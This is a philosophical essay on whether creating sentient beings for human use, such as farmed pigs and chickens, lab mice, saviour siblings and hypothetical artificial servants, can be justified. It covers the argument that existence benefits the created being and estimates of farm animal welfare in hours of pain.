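# Creating Sentient Beings for Human Benefit: Can It Be Justified?

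## What it means to create a sentient being for use

People breed very large numbers of animals for their own use: pigs and hens for food, mice for drug tests, and dogs for work or company. Parents occasionally conceive a child partly so that the child's tissue can save a sick brother or sister. Philosophers have also begun to argue about artificial minds that engineers might one day build to do human work, if such minds could feel anything. In each case someone creates a being whose life can go well or badly for it, and does so at least partly for someone else's benefit. The ethical question is whether that benefit, or anything else about the arrangement, can justify creating the being and then using it as planned. Most writing on this question comes from animal ethics, procreative ethics (the ethics of having children) and the Kantian tradition, which stresses respect for rational beings.

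### The scale of the practice

Most sentient beings created for human use are animals raised for food. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) collects slaughter figures from governments, and its *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) extended the series to 2024. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, added up the FAO's counts for all recorded land species. Its *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) gives a total of about 88 billion animals for 2024, the great majority of them chickens. The total is approximate because some countries' reporting is patchy. It was about 1.85% higher than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

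More animals come into existence for food than the FAO's slaughter total includes. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the total excludes deaths during production, such as those of the male chicks that egg producers kill. Nobody wanted these chicks, which exist only because producers cannot breed hens without also breeding cocks.

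There is no official count of farmed fish because the FAO reports them by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) divided the reported tonnage of each species by its usual slaughter weight, which gave an estimate of 124 billion fish for 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The range is wide because farmers sell the same species at very different sizes, and because about a fifth of the tonnage had no species-specific weight available. Fishcount, a project to which Mood belongs, has since extended the series to 2022, with an estimate of 133 billion (86 to 181 billion) for that year. The researchers work for animal welfare organisations, but others can check their method, and even the bottom of the range roughly equals the number of land animals killed for food each year. The number of fish has probably risen since,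 as the FAO estimates that total aquaculture output grew from 98.5 million tonnes in 2023 to 101.4 million in 2024.

Farmed land animals and fish together total about 220 billion a year, give or take tens of billions. This excludes wild-caught fish, which people kill but did not create. Farmed shrimps and other crustaceans should be included if they can feel, which is less certain than for fish. They would outnumber all the others combined, since Fishcount estimates there were 630 billion in 2022.

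### Sentience, moral status and welfare

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A pig that burns its snout feels pain, whereas a thermostat registers heat and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. In *Against Willing Servitude*, a paper about artificial servants, Bales (2024) defines sentience equivalently as "valenced consciousness". Detecting damage, which biologists call nociception, is not enough for sentience, because a creature might pull away from a hot surface without feeling pain. Mood and colleagues cite evidence that fish detect painful stimuli and also appear to be in a bad state afterwards.

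A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because of its use or value to others. If a man kicks his neighbour's car and then his neighbour's dog, the neighbour has a complaint about both, but there is a further reason not to kick the dog, for the dog's own sake. A reason to spare an animal does not always imply that the animal has moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it may lead people to mistreat each other, which is a reason for the sake of people. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for some moral status, though others base moral status on rational agency or extend it to trees and ecosystems, which feel nothing.

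Two people can agree that a pig has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, and still disagree about whether it may be killed for food. For utilitarians, moral status means only that the animal's pleasures and pains must be included in the sum that decides which act is best, so it does not rule out killing the animal if the sum favours doing so. Non-utilitarians think that moral status gives us reasons that come before any such sum and can conflict with it, and that someone who ignores those reasons wrongs the animal itself.

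A person is a being with the moral status of a typical adult human, whatever its species or material. A Martian or a machine could be a person, and on the common view every human infant is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this level "full moral status" and describes its core as a very strong presumption against killing, experimenting on or otherwise interfering with the being, even to save several others. The presumption may give way when very many lives are at stake, but even then there is reason for regret. If a rabbit has a lesser status, the reason not to kill it in a medical experiment is much weaker than the reason not to kill a person.

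Another explanation for that difference is that most animals lose less by dying than an adult human does. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who disagree about much else here, both hold that death is not very bad for most animals for this reason. On their view, a rabbit could have the same moral status as a person and we would still have much more reason to save the person. So someone who defends killing pigs but not people may be claiming that pigs have lower moral status, or only that they lose less by dying, and the two claims need different evidence.

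Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. Lameness lowers a pig's welfare, and straw to root in raises it, whether or not either affects the farmer's profits. A life worth living is one whose goods outweigh its evils for the one who lives it. A pig that spends its days rooting and dozing among its litter-mates probably has such a life, even if it is ill for one bad week, but a pig in pain from weaning to slaughter does not. Because the balance is taken over the whole life, a life can be worth living even if it ends with an hour of terror. This is also a low standard, since many people who we would say were badly wronged, such as neglected children, have lives that are clearly worth living.

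### Five separate acts

People who argue about "breeding animals for food" often have several different acts in mind. One is creating a being, and another is creating it for a purpose, which adds a motive. A third is designing its nature to suit that purpose, by selecting its parents, editing its genes or, with a machine, choosing what it will want. The last two are using the being and ending its life.

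A shepherd can do all five to a single dog. She breeds her bitch because she needs help with the sheep, and she picks a sire from a line of keen, steady workers. For eight years one of the pups gathers sheep, which by every sign it loves doing. When it slows down, she shoots it to save the cost of feeding it. Hardly anyone would object to what she does before the shooting, but many people would object to the shooting itself. The earlier steps don't help justify it. The dog would never have lived if she hadn't needed a sheepdog, but that doesn't obviously entitle her to shoot it when she no longer needs it.

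Creating an animal can also be wrong when killing it is not. A breeder who wants fashionable puppies produces one with a face so flat that it can barely breathe, and a vet puts it down because nothing else will relieve its suffering. The breeder did wrong in choosing the parents, but the vet's killing was a kindness. A judgment about one of the five acts therefore does not carry over to the others without further argument.

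The distinction between creating a being and creating it for a purpose is the hardest to see, because the motive cannot be observed in the animal. A planned puppy and an accidental one may lead identical lives. Philosophers disagree about whether the motive matters at all.

### Four cases

Four cases differ enough to put pressure on every part of the question.

Breeding pigs for meat involves all five acts, and the killing is planned from the start because there is no pork without it. Humans get food that many of them could replace with other food. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* puts the number of pigs killed at 3.8 million a day, or about 1.4 billion a year.

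A laboratory breeds a mouse for an experiment, perhaps from a strain that scientists have altered to grow tumours. Researchers give it an untested drug, watch what happens, and kill it to look at the tissue. Laboratories use far fewer animals than farms do. They aim to treat human disease, which is a weightier benefit than a meal but much less certain to come from any particular mouse. The laboratory wants such a mouse because it will grow tumours, whereas breeders select pigs mainly to grow fast, and any suffering that follows is a side effect.

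Some parents conceive a child as a tissue donor for an older child who has a blood disease that a transplant could cure and no matching relative. A clinic creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation, tests them and implants one whose tissue matches. At birth, doctors collect blood from the umbilical cord, which does not harm the baby. If that treatment fails, the parents may later want her bone marrow, which requires an operation on a child too young to consent. Nobody intends to end her life, and her parents may well love her as much as they love their older child. No one has altered her either. The parents chose which of several possible children to have, and she would otherwise not have been born.

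Bales considers a case in which engineers design an artificial person to serve. As far as anyone knows, no such being exists. Bales takes present AI systems to lack moral status, though he notes that some philosophers think they might have it. He assumes for the sake of argument that some future systems will have moral status, since consciousness may depend on kinds of information processing that a machine could carry out. A willing servant is a being that wants to serve and has no contrary desire. The ones Bales imagines are about as intelligent as humans, want nothing except to serve, are happy doing it, never have to do anything immoral, and could walk away at any time.

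This last case is useful because it involves no pain, coercion or slaughter, so if anything is still wrong, it must lie in the creating, the purpose or the design. Bales thinks the wrong lies partly in what the servant wants and partly in the makers' reason for giving it those wants. He concludes that there is a pro tanto reason against creating such servants, meaning one that has real weight but can be outweighed. He leaves aside how people should treat a servant that already exists.

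### Who is better off?

Ordinary moral thinking compares how someone fares with how they would have fared otherwise. Creating a being complicates this comparison, because without that act there would have been no individual to compare.

Suppose a farmer can stock her fields with a hardy breed of pig or with a cheaper breed that tends to go lame. Either way the pigs will have lives worth living, but the lame pigs' lives will be worse. She buys the cheaper breed. Has she done anything wrong? None of her pigs would have been better off had she chosen differently, because other pigs would have existed instead.

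On the person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs or is worse for some particular individual, which can be an animal. Someone who holds this view must either conclude that the farmer did nothing wrong or explain how she wronged the lame pigs without making them worse off. On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better without being better for any particular individual. Someone who accepts this view can say that a field of healthy pigs is a better outcome than a field of lame ones. The two views do not directly contradict each other, since the person-affecting view is about which acts are wrong and the impersonal view is about which outcomes are better. A person might accept both and think the farmer brought about the worse outcome without doing wrong.

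A drawback of the impersonal view is that it seems to give us some reason to breed contented pigs. If an outcome is better with healthy pigs in place of lame ones, it is natural to think it is also better with extra contented pigs in place of no pigs. The person-affecting view does not lead to this conclusion, because a pig that nobody breeds is not harmed.

### Four ways to justify it

Defenders of creating beings for use make four main arguments. The first is that the created being benefits: the pig has a life worth living, and it has that life only because people eat pork. The second is that the total good is greater, counting both the pig's contentment and the diner's pleasure. This argument requires the impersonal view if the pig's existence is to count as a gain. The third is that the benefit to others outweighs the harm. This is the usual defence of creating the mouse, since no one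 claims that the tumour is good for it. The fourth is that the being does not mind.

Several of these can work together. In the case for artificial servants that Bales describes and then attacks, the servants enjoy serving and humans benefit too, so everyone seems to gain. Willingness is the strangest of the four because the makers can create it. It doesn't help justify using pigs or mice as they now are, since pigs have no view about being eaten and mice try to escape when held.

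## The argument that existence benefits the created being

The existence argument spells out the first of the four justifications, that the created being benefits. In the case of a pig, the steps are:

1. The pig would not exist if people did not breed pigs for meat.
2. Its life is worth living, even counting the early death.
3. A life worth living is a benefit to the one who lives it, or at least no harm.
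4. So the pig has no complaint against the people who breed and kill it.
5. So they may breed it and kill it.

Whether real pigs have lives worth living depends on how farmers keep them. But suppose one pig has such a life. It gets six months of straw, company and plenty to eat, then a quick death.

The argument fails if the created being's life is not worth living. *The argument from existence, blood-sports, and 'sport-slaves'* (Humphreys, 2014) discusses the pheasants and partridges that British breeders raise by the million for people to shoot. Some people defend even intensive rearing, despite the suffering it involves, on the ground that the birds would not otherwise exist. Humphreys answers that mere existence is no benefit, and that some lives are so bad that we may have an obligation not to start them. The defence is much stronger if the birds live well until they are shot.

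### From Stephen's pig to Zangwill's sheep

The argument is older than the philosophers who made it famous. Henry Salt, a former Eton schoolmaster who campaigned for vegetarianism, recalled in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923) that Sir Herbert Maxwell had used it in an 1883 House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting. Maxwell argued that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all.

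The critic Leslie Stephen gave the argument its best-known form ten years later. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), he wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon". If everyone kept the Jewish ban on pork, he said, there would be no pigs. The pig dies young, he argued, but in return it gets a good sty, daily food and a superior race of beings to attend to its comforts. Stephen thought this made kindness to animals the weakest argument for vegetarianism. D. G. Ritchie, a professor of logic at St Andrews, made the same point about sheep and cattle in *Natural Rights* (1895). He was probably echoing Stephen, since he introduced his remark about pigs with "it has been well said". Stephen reprinted his essay in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896).

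Stephen says that the pig "makes a good bargain of it". But a bargain needs two parties, and the pig did not yet exist to agree to the terms. Stephen should have seen this, since a few pages earlier he writes that a monkey could complain of the injustice of not being a man only if it had existed before its creation and already had claims. At most, then, he can mean that a life worth living is a benefit to the pig.

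The philosopher Nick Zangwill has recently gone much further than either of them. He argues that where a long-standing practice of eating animals has given them good lives, people have a duty to continue it. He applies this only to animals that live well, such as sheep grazing outdoors in New Zealand, and accepts that other duties can outweigh it. Humans and sheep have benefited each other for thousands of years, he says, and this history creates obligations, much as what our parents did for us obliges us to look after them in old age. Because he isn't trying to maximize happiness, his argument doesn't commit him to the view that farmers should breed as many sheep as the land will hold.

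Zangwill imagines an animal that can speak for an hour and pleads for its life. He would tell it that it is a selfish free rider, like someone who uses public services but dodges tax. He argues that the animal has benefited from the practice of raising animals for meat, and that if every animal were spared, the practice would end and no more of these animals would be bred.

In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), Salt's answer to Stephen and Ritchie, the pig protests that it had no say in being born and adds, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". A tax-dodger is unfair to others who accepted the same benefits and paid a share of what they had. The sheep could not have declined the benefit, and it has to give up the rest of its life in return. The comparison with parents is no better, because we owe our parents care, which is good for them. Zangwill admits that the killing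 does not benefit the sheep at the time, but says it is still just, as a punishment can be. But punishment is for wrongdoing, and the sheep has done nothing wrong.

### Comparing a life with no life

Salt also objected, more abstractly, to the idea that life benefits the pig at all. To call life a benefit seems to mean comparing a living pig with no pig. Salt says in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* that we can call an existence happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". A man may be glad that he was born, but he must already exist to be glad. In *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Salt (1928) wrote that there is no such thing as a non-existent animal and that our duties to animals begin when they are born.

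If Salt is right that existence and non-existence can't be compared, nobody has done the pig a favour. But suppose a farmer knowingly breeds a calf with a disease that will keep it in agony until it dies at three weeks old. Most of us would say that it would have been better for the calf never to have lived, and Salt's objection would rule out that judgement too. Heikkinen (2025) argues in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* that if one life can be worse than no life, it is hard to explain why another cannot be better.

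Salt could answer that the calf's life is bad for it without being worse for it than never existing. His own words allow this, since he grants that an existence can be unhappy. But then a contented pig's life is good for it, so creating the pig can still benefit it. This is roughly the position of Jeff McMahan, who holds that causing an animal to exist can be good for it without being better for it than never existing. On this view, Salt is right that uncreated pigs miss nothing, and the defender of pork can say only that the pig has a good life, not that living and being eaten is better for it than never living at all.

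Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz think that existing can be better for someone than never existing. On their account, one outcome is better for an individual than another if anyone who cared about that individual for its own sake ought to prefer it. For example, a guardian angel responsible for a particular pig should choose a world where the pig lives contentedly over a world without it, so existence is better for the pig.

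Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that existing can be better for a living pig than never existing, even though never existing would not have been worse for it. One might object that if existing is better for the pig, never existing would have been worse for it, which is impossible because there would have been no pig. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz treat "better for" as a relation between two possible states of the world and an individual. If the pig exists, all three are there and the relation can hold. If the pig had never existed, the individual would have been missing, so nothing would have been better or worse for it.

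This answers the logical worry, but one can still doubt the angel example. Caring about a pig for its own sake certainly involves wanting it to do well if it exists, but it is less clear that it involves wanting the pig to exist. A couple who would love any child they had don't have to prefer, out of love for that child, a world that contains it.

Heikkinen thinks the defender of meat should avoid the dispute by claiming only that life is not worse for the pig than never existing. That is enough for the argument, even if life doesn't benefit the pig. Tatjana Višak, a philosopher who argues that bringing an animal into existence can neither benefit nor harm it, would have to accept this weaker claim. So would Salt, because if no comparison is possible, the pig isn't worse off. Heikkinen adds that if no life could meet even this low standard, hardly anyone would be justified in having children.

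The weaker premise is therefore much safer, but it doesn't support every conclusion people have wanted to draw from the argument. A pig that is merely no worse off has not gained from the arrangement. If sheep got no benefit from the practice of eating them, Zangwill's talking animal owes nothing in return.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar denies even the weaker premise. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and although he writes mainly about humans, he thinks this is true of every sentient being. His argument compares two cases, one in which a being exists and one in which it never does:

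| | The being exists | The being never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing where pain is concerned, because the absence of pain is good and its presence is bad. He holds that the pleasures of existing are no advantage over never existing, because missing a pleasure is bad only for someone who exists to be deprived of it. On this view, never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, so any life with some pain in it, however happy otherwise, is worse for the being who lives it than never existing.

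Benatar's main argument for the table is that it explains other things we believe. For instance, we are sad for people who live in misery in a distant country, but we aren't sad for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The main reply is that Benatar judges the two entries in the right-hand column, absent pain and absent pleasure, by different standards. If a thing can be good or bad only for someone who exists, absent pain is not good, because nobody exists to benefit from it. If we judge instead by the interests of the being that might have lived, absent pain is good, but absent pleasure is bad, since that being would have had an interest in pleasure too. The asymmetry disappears under either standard. Zangwill takes the first, pointing out that the number seven feels no pain and that there is nothing good about that.

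I would be no help to critics of farming in particular if Benatar were right.

His conclusion applies to the farmer's own children as well as the pigs, so anyone who relies on it to condemn breeding animals for meat must also condemn having children. It also implies that a life that is happy except for one pinprick harms whoever lives it, and most people find it easier to doubt the table than to believe that.

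### A benefit that nobody is owed

The beliefs Benatar wants to explain are still worth taking seriously. If a couple know that any child they conceived would live briefly and in constant pain, they have a strong reason not to conceive one. But if they know the child would be happy, most of us don't think they have a comparable reason to go ahead for the child's sake. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry.

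Its most natural explanation comes from the person-affecting view, as Heikkinen explains, and doesn't need Benatar's table. The miserable child could complain, but the happy child that the couple never conceive doesn't exist to be wronged. Humphreys draws the same contrast for birds. Killing a happy pheasant deprives it of the rest of its life, whereas deciding not to breed pheasants deprives no pheasant of anything.

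Even if existence is a benefit, it differs from a benefit like giving a hungry man a sandwich, because if a being is never created, there is no one who goes without.

 

A pig that is never created is not deprived of anything. If everyone gave up pork, there would soon be very few pigs, but no pig would have lost its life by not being born. In the same essay in which he warns vegetarians of a world without pigs, Stephen himself noticed that a species can die out without any of its members suffering, writing that "a corporation may be suppressed without injury to its members."

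This is a serious problem for Zangwill, who thinks that universal veganism would be the greatest disaster for animals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Part of his answer is that the existence of happy sheep is good, whether or not it is good *for* anyone. That may be true, but it appeals to the impersonal view and no longer relies on the claim that the practice benefits the sheep. He also says that our duties are to the sheep alive now, because of what humans and sheep have done for each other. But those sheep gain nothing from the breeding of the next flock. If we owe them something, letting them grow old seems a better way to fulfil that duty.

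The procreation asymmetry is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that people *may* breed pigs. Someone can believe that the pleasures in a life make up for its pains without believing that they are a reason to start that life. Most parents probably think something like this. They don't believe they owed it to their daughter to conceive her, but they believe the happiness they could expect for her made it all right to do so, even though she was bound to suffer sometimes. A farmer can make the same argument for creating a contented pig, but he would need a further argument to justify killing it.

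### The slave-breeder's plea

Salt thought the reasoning would excuse far too much. In a passage from *The Humanities of Diet* (1914) that Heikkinen quotes, Salt says that it "has, in fact, been the plea of the slave-breeder". He adds that it would also let parents treat their children almost any way they liked and let cannibals breed their victims for food.

The same argument can be made about a human instead of the pig. Suppose a slave-owner encourages births on his plantation because children are worth money to him. One of them is a girl who would not otherwise have existed. Her life is hard and unfree, but she has people she loves, and on balance it is worth living. By the existence argument, she has no complaint and he may keep her as a slave. Humphreys gives a version in which breeders raise humans in comfort and sportsmen then shoot them. Both conclusions are monstrous, so something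 must be wrong with the argument, at least as it applies to humans.

The argument runs into trouble when it moves from creating a being to using it. The girl can be glad that she was born and still object to being a slave. Whatever good her owner did her by causing her to exist, he could have freed her on any day since. Likewise, on the morning of the slaughter, the farmer can kill the pig or let it live, but he can no longer choose for it never to have existed. As Humphreys says, giving a creature a good life does not permit us to take that life away. The goodness of the life counts against killing the animal, because it has more to lose.

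A farmer might reply that he would never have bred the pig if he couldn't kill it. That is probably true, but the slave-owner can say the same about the girl. If his unwillingness to create her on better terms doesn't excuse him, it is hard to see why the farmer's should excuse the farmer. Abelard Podgorski, who developed the most careful recent version of the argument, accepts that farmers wrong their animals and defends only the people who buy the meat.

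Heikkinen describes a case to test whether the argument succeeds when nobody does anything further to the being after creating it. People breed children whose kidneys will save the lives of others. The children live in something like a kindergarten, where robots could do all the caring. They have painful illnesses that nobody can prevent, and all of them die of natural causes at seven. Their lives are worth living, they get the best treatment possible, and nobody kills them. Nobody could have spared them after they were created, so the existence argument implies that the practice is permissible. Heikkinen finds that absurd, as most readers will. One possible explanation is that the practice uses the children merely as means, though Heikkinen is unsure how strong that explanation is. Whatever the explanation, a life worth living does not seem enough to justify creating a human for use.

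### If moral status makes the difference

Zangwill replies that humans, unlike pigs, can examine their own thoughts and change them. He says this gives them rights that animals lack, so nobody may breed humans to eat them, even if those humans would benefit. He adds that the case is fanciful because no group of humans has ever depended for its existence on being eaten. This last point is fair about cannibalism but not about slavery, since slave-owners did profit from the births of enslaved children, some of whom would presumably never have been born otherwise.

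Suppose, though, that there is such a difference in moral status, and that it explains why people may kill pigs but not humans. It then seems that we can justify pork without appealing to the fact that farming caused the pig to exist. If pigs have a status low enough that we may kill them for food, we may also kill a wild boar, which no farmer caused to exist. Otherwise, the difference in status does not show that killing pigs is permissible. Heikkinen concludes that once we have an argument for treating humans and animals differently, we probably no longer need the existence argument.

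The same is true when the justification is human need. Humphreys allows that a desperately poor woman may be justified in killing her goats to feed her family, because the family's lives are at stake and humans lose more by dying than goats do. But she would be just as justified if the goats had wandered in from the hills, so the fact that she bred them and gave them a good life adds nothing to her case.

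A defender of the existence argument can resist this conclusion by limiting the role of moral status. Perhaps humans have rights that no earlier benefit can cancel, while animals have weaker claims that an earlier benefit can cancel. The difference in status would then explain only why the argument doesn't apply to humans, and the pig's debt for its existence would still be part of the justification. Zangwill's view also gives existence a role of this kind, since he thinks we have a duty to eat sheep but no duty to eat wild animals. So the charge of redundancy does not refute every version of the argument.

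But this version implies something hard to believe even about animals, that the person who caused an animal to exist may treat it more freely than anyone else may. For example, one shepherd might have bred her own sheepdog and another taken in a stray. Both dogs have had good lives and are now too old to work. If existence is a benefit that cancels an animal's claims, the first shepherd has a better excuse for shooting her dog than the second. Most people would say that she has no better excuse, and many would say that she owes her dog more, because she caused it to exist and so to need care. Robin Attfield, whom Humphreys quotes on genetic engineering, agrees that people who become responsible for how well an animal can live acquire strong obligations to it, and writes that "even creation has its ethics".

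## Whether animals bred for use have lives worth living

The existence argument works only if the animal's life is worth living. Philosophers usually stipulate that it is, but for animals on actual farms, evidence can support or undermine that claim. In Britain, the Farm Animal Welfare Council (2009), which advised the government, proposed as a policy aim that every farm animal should have a life worth living from its own point of view, and that a growing number should have a good life. Finding out which animals have lives worth living requires measuring how well their lives go.

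### Ways of measuring an animal's welfare

Preference tests are one way to study animal welfare. Researchers let a hen choose between a pen with litter and one without, or weight a door and measure how hard she will push it to reach a nest. These tests show what she wants and roughly how much she wants it. They don't show whether her life is worth living, because she may prefer one pen and still be miserable in both, and researchers can't offer her the choice of never having lived.

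Researchers also look for physical and behavioural signs. If a lame chicken walks more after a painkiller, it was probably in pain before. An animal that still eats but no longer plays is probably worse off than one that does both. Such signs are easy to miss in chickens, because prey animals tend not to show pain openly.

A third method is to ask people who know the farms to score them. Some scoring systems cover good experiences as well as bad ones. Faunalytics' *Measuring A “Good Life” For Farmed Animals* describes one for beef cattle, broilers (chickens raised for meat) and pigs. It includes experiences such as play, company and chances to learn.

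The Welfare Footprint Institute has made the most detailed attempt to combine such evidence. It estimates how many hours an average animal spends in pain, counting any unpleasant feeling as pain, including fear, hunger and frustration. It sorts these hours into four levels. An animal can ignore *annoying* pain most of the time. An animal in *hurtful* pain is aware of it for most of the day and stops playing, but still eats and forages. *Disabling* pain prevents all enjoyment. *Excruciating* pain, such as the pain of being scalded, is intolerable even for a few seconds.

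For each harm, the researchers estimate how long an affected animal spends at each level of pain, then multiply by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes ten hours of disabling pain and 70% of the flock get it, the average is seven hours of disabling pain per bird.

### Hours of pain in chickens

The institute's laying-hen study compares cages with aviaries, which are indoor barns where hens can move about, perch and nest. Its broiler study compares fast-growing breeds, which reach 2.5 kilograms in about 42 days, with breeds that take about 56 days. The web page *Quantifying animal suffering* gives the totals for a caged hen, and the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* gives the reductions used to calculate the other columns.

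| Average bird | Caged hen | Aviary hen | Fast-growing broiler | Slower-growing broiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurtful pain** | 4,054 hours | about 1,740 hours | about 330 hours | about 250 hours |
| **Disabling pain** | 431 hours | about 156 hours | about 50 hours | about 17 hours |
| **Excruciating pain** | about 3 minutes | about 3 minutes | about 32 seconds | about 7 seconds |

A caged hen also has 6,721 hours of annoying pain, which brings her total to about 11,200 hours. That is twice her waking time during 50 weeks of laying, at 16 hours a day. The total can exceed her waking time because the researchers estimate each harm separately, so an hour with two pains counts twice.

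The institute estimates that about three-quarters of the caged hen's disabling pain comes from having no nest to lay in. It is reasonable to think this frustration is severe, but classing it with a bad fracture is a judgement. If it were classed one level lower, the estimate would fall from 431 hours of disabling pain to about 107.

Broken breastbones are another major cause of pain in laying hens. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* explains that constant laying probably takes calcium from the skeleton and weakens it. Aviary hens may break their breastbones more often than caged hens because they have room to fly and can hit things, though recent studies dispute this.

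For broilers, the worst problem is lameness. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* says that muscle grows faster than bone in these birds, which strains their joints. The study found that slower-growing birds have 33 fewer hours of disabling pain over their whole lives (range 13 to 53), even though they live two weeks longer, which critics worried would mean two more weeks of pain. The result for hurtful pain is much less certain, ranging from 260 fewer hours to 99 more.

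Neither study covers every harm. The broiler totals, for example, leave out infections and skin burns from dirty litter. Some of the evidence behind those totals is also limited. The Welfare Footprint Institute notes that few researchers have followed birds over time to see when lameness starts, and that little is known about how strongly broilers want to forage or perch.

A 2025 article in *Nature Food* applied the same method to the European version of the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for food companies. It found that a slower-growing bird has at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain, according to SEI, the research institute of one of its authors. This matches the earlier figure, but because the method is also the same, it adds little independent support. More evidence may come from the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, a forthcoming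 book by more than 60 scientists that will cover the breeding birds and the male chicks.

### Ratings of pigs and cattle

The published hours cover chickens. The best-known comparison with pigs and cattle is in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011), by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk. It scores American farm animals from −10 to 10, where a negative score means the animal would be better off dead. Knutsson (2013) reproduced the scores and asked Norwood how he arrived at them.

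| Animal | Raised for the product | Kept for breeding |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 6 | 8 |
| Dairy cows | 4 | – |
| Veal calves | −8 | – |
| Pigs, conventional | −2 | −7 |
| Pigs with shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
| Broilers | 3 | −4 |
| Hens in cages | −8 | 3 |
| Cage-free hens | 2 | 3 |

Norwood told Knutsson that the scores were "little more than judgment calls", which he made by trying to imagine what the animals feel over their whole lives. Slaughter hardly affected the scores because it is over quickly, whereas a breeding sow spends much of her life in a crate. He also said that the killing of male chicks would count against eggs even if the chicks felt nothing, although he couldn't explain exactly why. That is a moral objection to the industry, and it should not affect a score for how a hen's life goes for her. It can't have changed the scores much, since cage-free farms kill male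 chicks too and their hens still scored 2.

Pigs seem to score low mostly because of how farmers keep them, since pigs with pasture do as well as dairy cows. The beef score also needs caution, because it too depends on how farmers keep the animals. *Assessing animal welfare at the farm and group level* reports that American beef cattle mostly graze on open range, but that farmers then often ship them long distances to feedlots. Cattle that stay on grass until slaughter avoid the feedlot and the trip there.

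Norwood's most surprising score is the 3 for broilers, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's estimate of 50 hours of disabling pain in a six-week life. This score matters more than any other number in the table because there are so many broilers. Norwood didn't count hours, so we can't tell whether he thought broilers suffer less than the institute estimates or thought the good parts of their lives make up for the suffering.

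### One chicken's life added up

Suppose we try to work out whether a slower-growing broiler has a life worth living. It lives for 56 days and is awake for about 17 hours a day, or about 952 hours in total. It spends about 250 of those hours in hurtful pain and 17 in disabling pain. We can assume that it is comfortable for the other 685, though this is generous because it ignores annoying pain.

Now assume that an hour of hurtful pain cancels out exactly one hour of comfort, and that an hour of disabling pain cancels out *w* hours. Leaving aside the few seconds of excruciating pain, the total in hours of comfort is:

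685 − 250 − 17*w* = 435 − 17*w*

The total is positive if *w* is below about 26 and negative above that. The same sum for a fast-growing broiler, with 714 waking hours, is 4 − 50*w*.

| Weight of disabling pain (*w*) | Slower-growing broiler | Fast-growing broiler |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +350 | −246 |
| 10 | +265 | −496 |
| 30 | −75 | −1,496 |
| 50 | −415 | −2,496 |

The lifespan in this sum is the typical age at slaughter. The hours of pain are estimated partly from surveys of how many birds go lame and partly from judgements about how much lameness hurts and for how long. The hours of comfort and the weights are assumptions.

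Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?*, made a fuller calculation of this kind using two sets of weights, his own and one based on guesses by Laura Duffy, a former researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In his own set, an hour of disabling pain is ten times as bad as an hour of comfort is good, and the slower-growing broiler's life comes out very slightly better than nothing. In the other set, the ratio is about 31, and the same broiler's life comes out slightly worse than nothing. Caged hens and fast-growing broilers have clearly negative lives under both sets.

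The result for fast-growing broilers is less certain than it looks, because it also depends on how good comfort is. Grilo assumes that an hour of comfort is only as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. Under Duffy's weights, that makes a comfortable hour about a sixth as good as a fully healthy one. If each comfortable hour instead counts as a fully healthy one, the fast-growing broiler's total rises to about zero under the same weights. That would be a very optimistic view of a bird that can barely walk by the end of its life, but the hours of pain alone don't rule it out.

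Excruciating pain can also matter a great deal, even though it is brief. Under Grilo's own weights, it is 100,000 times as intense as a healthy life, so seven seconds of it cancel out about 194 hours of comfort. That is most of the slower-growing broiler's surplus at a weight of ten. Under Duffy's weights, the same seven seconds cancel out little more than an hour.

### Where zero lies

A life is worth living when the good in it outweighs the bad. Better data would narrow the dispute about where the two balance. The Welfare Footprint Institute suggests testing how hard hungry birds will work for food, and similar tests could show how much discomfort a hen accepts to reach a dustbath. But a hen in such a test acts on what she wants now. She can't weigh ten minutes of agony at the end of her life against a year of scratching in the straw, so someone else has to do it for her, and two people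 with the same data may reasonably disagree.

Some philosophers doubt that enough comfort can always make up for severe pain. *The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, presents an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for some deep suffering. One premise is that adding happy lives makes an outcome worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. The argument compares whole populations, so it doesn't show that a moment of agony makes an otherwise good life not worth living. Someone who did believe that about single lives would give excruciating pain unlimited weight, so no amount of comfort could bring the total above zero.

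Grilo thinks the zero point can still be estimated, although he is very unsure of his results. He wants researchers to count hours of pleasure as carefully as hours of pain and to study how intense each is. The Welfare Footprint Institute has begun to move in this direction by including pleasant experiences, from contentment to intense pleasure, in its *Welfare Footprint Framework*.

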